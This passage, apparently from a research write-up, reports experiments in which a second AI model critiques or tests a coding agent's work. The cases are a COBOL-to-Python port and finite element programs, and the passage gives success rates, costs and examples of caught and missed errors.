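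The critic gained the most on Terminal-Bench. On SWE-bench Verified, it did about as well as refusing the first attempt, for much less money. In one task, Qwen3.7-Max had to rewrite a COBOL program in Python, and its version passed its own tests on valid and invalid transactions. The critic then tried a subtraction that went below zero. The Python version wrote a minus sign, which the original program's unsigned field leaves out, so the record had the wrong format. Qwen3.7-Max reproduced the problem, fixed it and passed the task.

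The critic in that case costs about a sixth as much per input token as the model whose mistake it found, so it is unlikely to have succeeded through greater ability. It had the advantage of not having written the code, and its only job was to look for faults. This supports the view that agents leave some of their ability to check unused. The researchers didn't test a second copy of the coding model as the critic, so part of the benefit may come from pairing models that make different mistakes.

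Showing the critic the agent's full trajectory helped on Terminal-Bench, made no consistent difference on SWE-bench Verified, and hurt on 18 visual tasks judged in blind comparisons by people. More checking had diminishing returns. On Terminal-Bench, the agent solved 62.7% of tasks after one round with one critic, 65.6% after two rounds and 66.1% after four.

### A coder that can't submit its own work

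Hamdi and colleagues divided the work more strictly, in an experiment they describe as exploratory. One model writes the finite element program, and another tests it and alone decides when to submit. The tester works from the task description and can run the program, but it can't read the source code, so it can't copy the expected answers from there. Its tests stay in place and run again on every new version. The coder receives written feedback and the names of the failing tests, but not the tests themselves.

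They used GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in both roles, with five attempts at each of the 17 tasks. From these attempts they estimated the chance that three in a row would succeed. A task solved in four of five attempts scores only 40% on this measure, because only four of the ten possible groups of three contain no failure.

| Set-up | Correct programs | Three correct in a row |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra alone, one response | 82.4% | 68.8% |
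| Claude Fable 5.1 alone, one response | 87.1% | 79.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra codes, Claude Fable 5.1 tests | 92.9% | 88.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 codes, GPT-6 Astra tests | 88.2% | 84.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 alone, one response | 78.8% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 alone, able to run code (simpler harness) | 85.9% | 77.1% |

The rise from 68.8% or 79.4% to 88.8% may not come entirely from the separate tester, because the pair could also run code and revise, while the models working alone wrote a single response and could not run any code. In the last two rows, running code added about 11 points for Claude Opus 5 with no second agent. Neither GPT-6 Astra nor Claude Fable 5.1 worked alone with the ability to run code, so the tester's own contribution is unknown. With Fable as the coder, the share of correct programs rose by only about one point.

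The 85 runs with Fable as tester cost $65.72, or about 77 cents per program. Claude Opus 5 working alone in the simpler harness cost $38.54 for 85 runs, partly because GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 cost about twice as much per token as Opus 5. Hamdi and colleagues propose comparing the pair with a single agent that has the same budget, which would be a fairer test.

In one run, a second model's tests exposed errors that the programmer's own check had missed. Claude Fable 5.1 had written a program for a rubber-like material and checked it on a uniform stretch, where it matched the known exact answer almost perfectly. GPT-6 Astra tried other loads and meshes, and seven of its 15 tests failed. After Fable corrected the program, four still failed. Astra then moved the whole boundary of the body by the same amount, which should move every interior point equally, and found an interior point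 in the wrong place. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative and fixed it. The third version passed all 27 tests and the benchmark's own evaluation. Fable could make both repairs once it had a failing case, but its own test had been too easy to produce one.

The tester helped much less when neither model knew the mathematics. The two pairings submitted 16 wrong programs, and 15 of these were among the 20 written for two tasks that required the formulas for the Specht triangle, which is used to calculate how thin plates bend. In each of the 15 failures, the tester approved a program that had passed all its tests. When the researchers supplied the formulas in another version of the plate task, all ten programs were correct. Both models also scored 100% on the Specht formulas in the separate test-writing exercise, where the prompt described which behaviour to test. The faulty programs in that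 exercise may have been easier to detect than the coders' actual mistakes, or the models may have needed to be told what to test.
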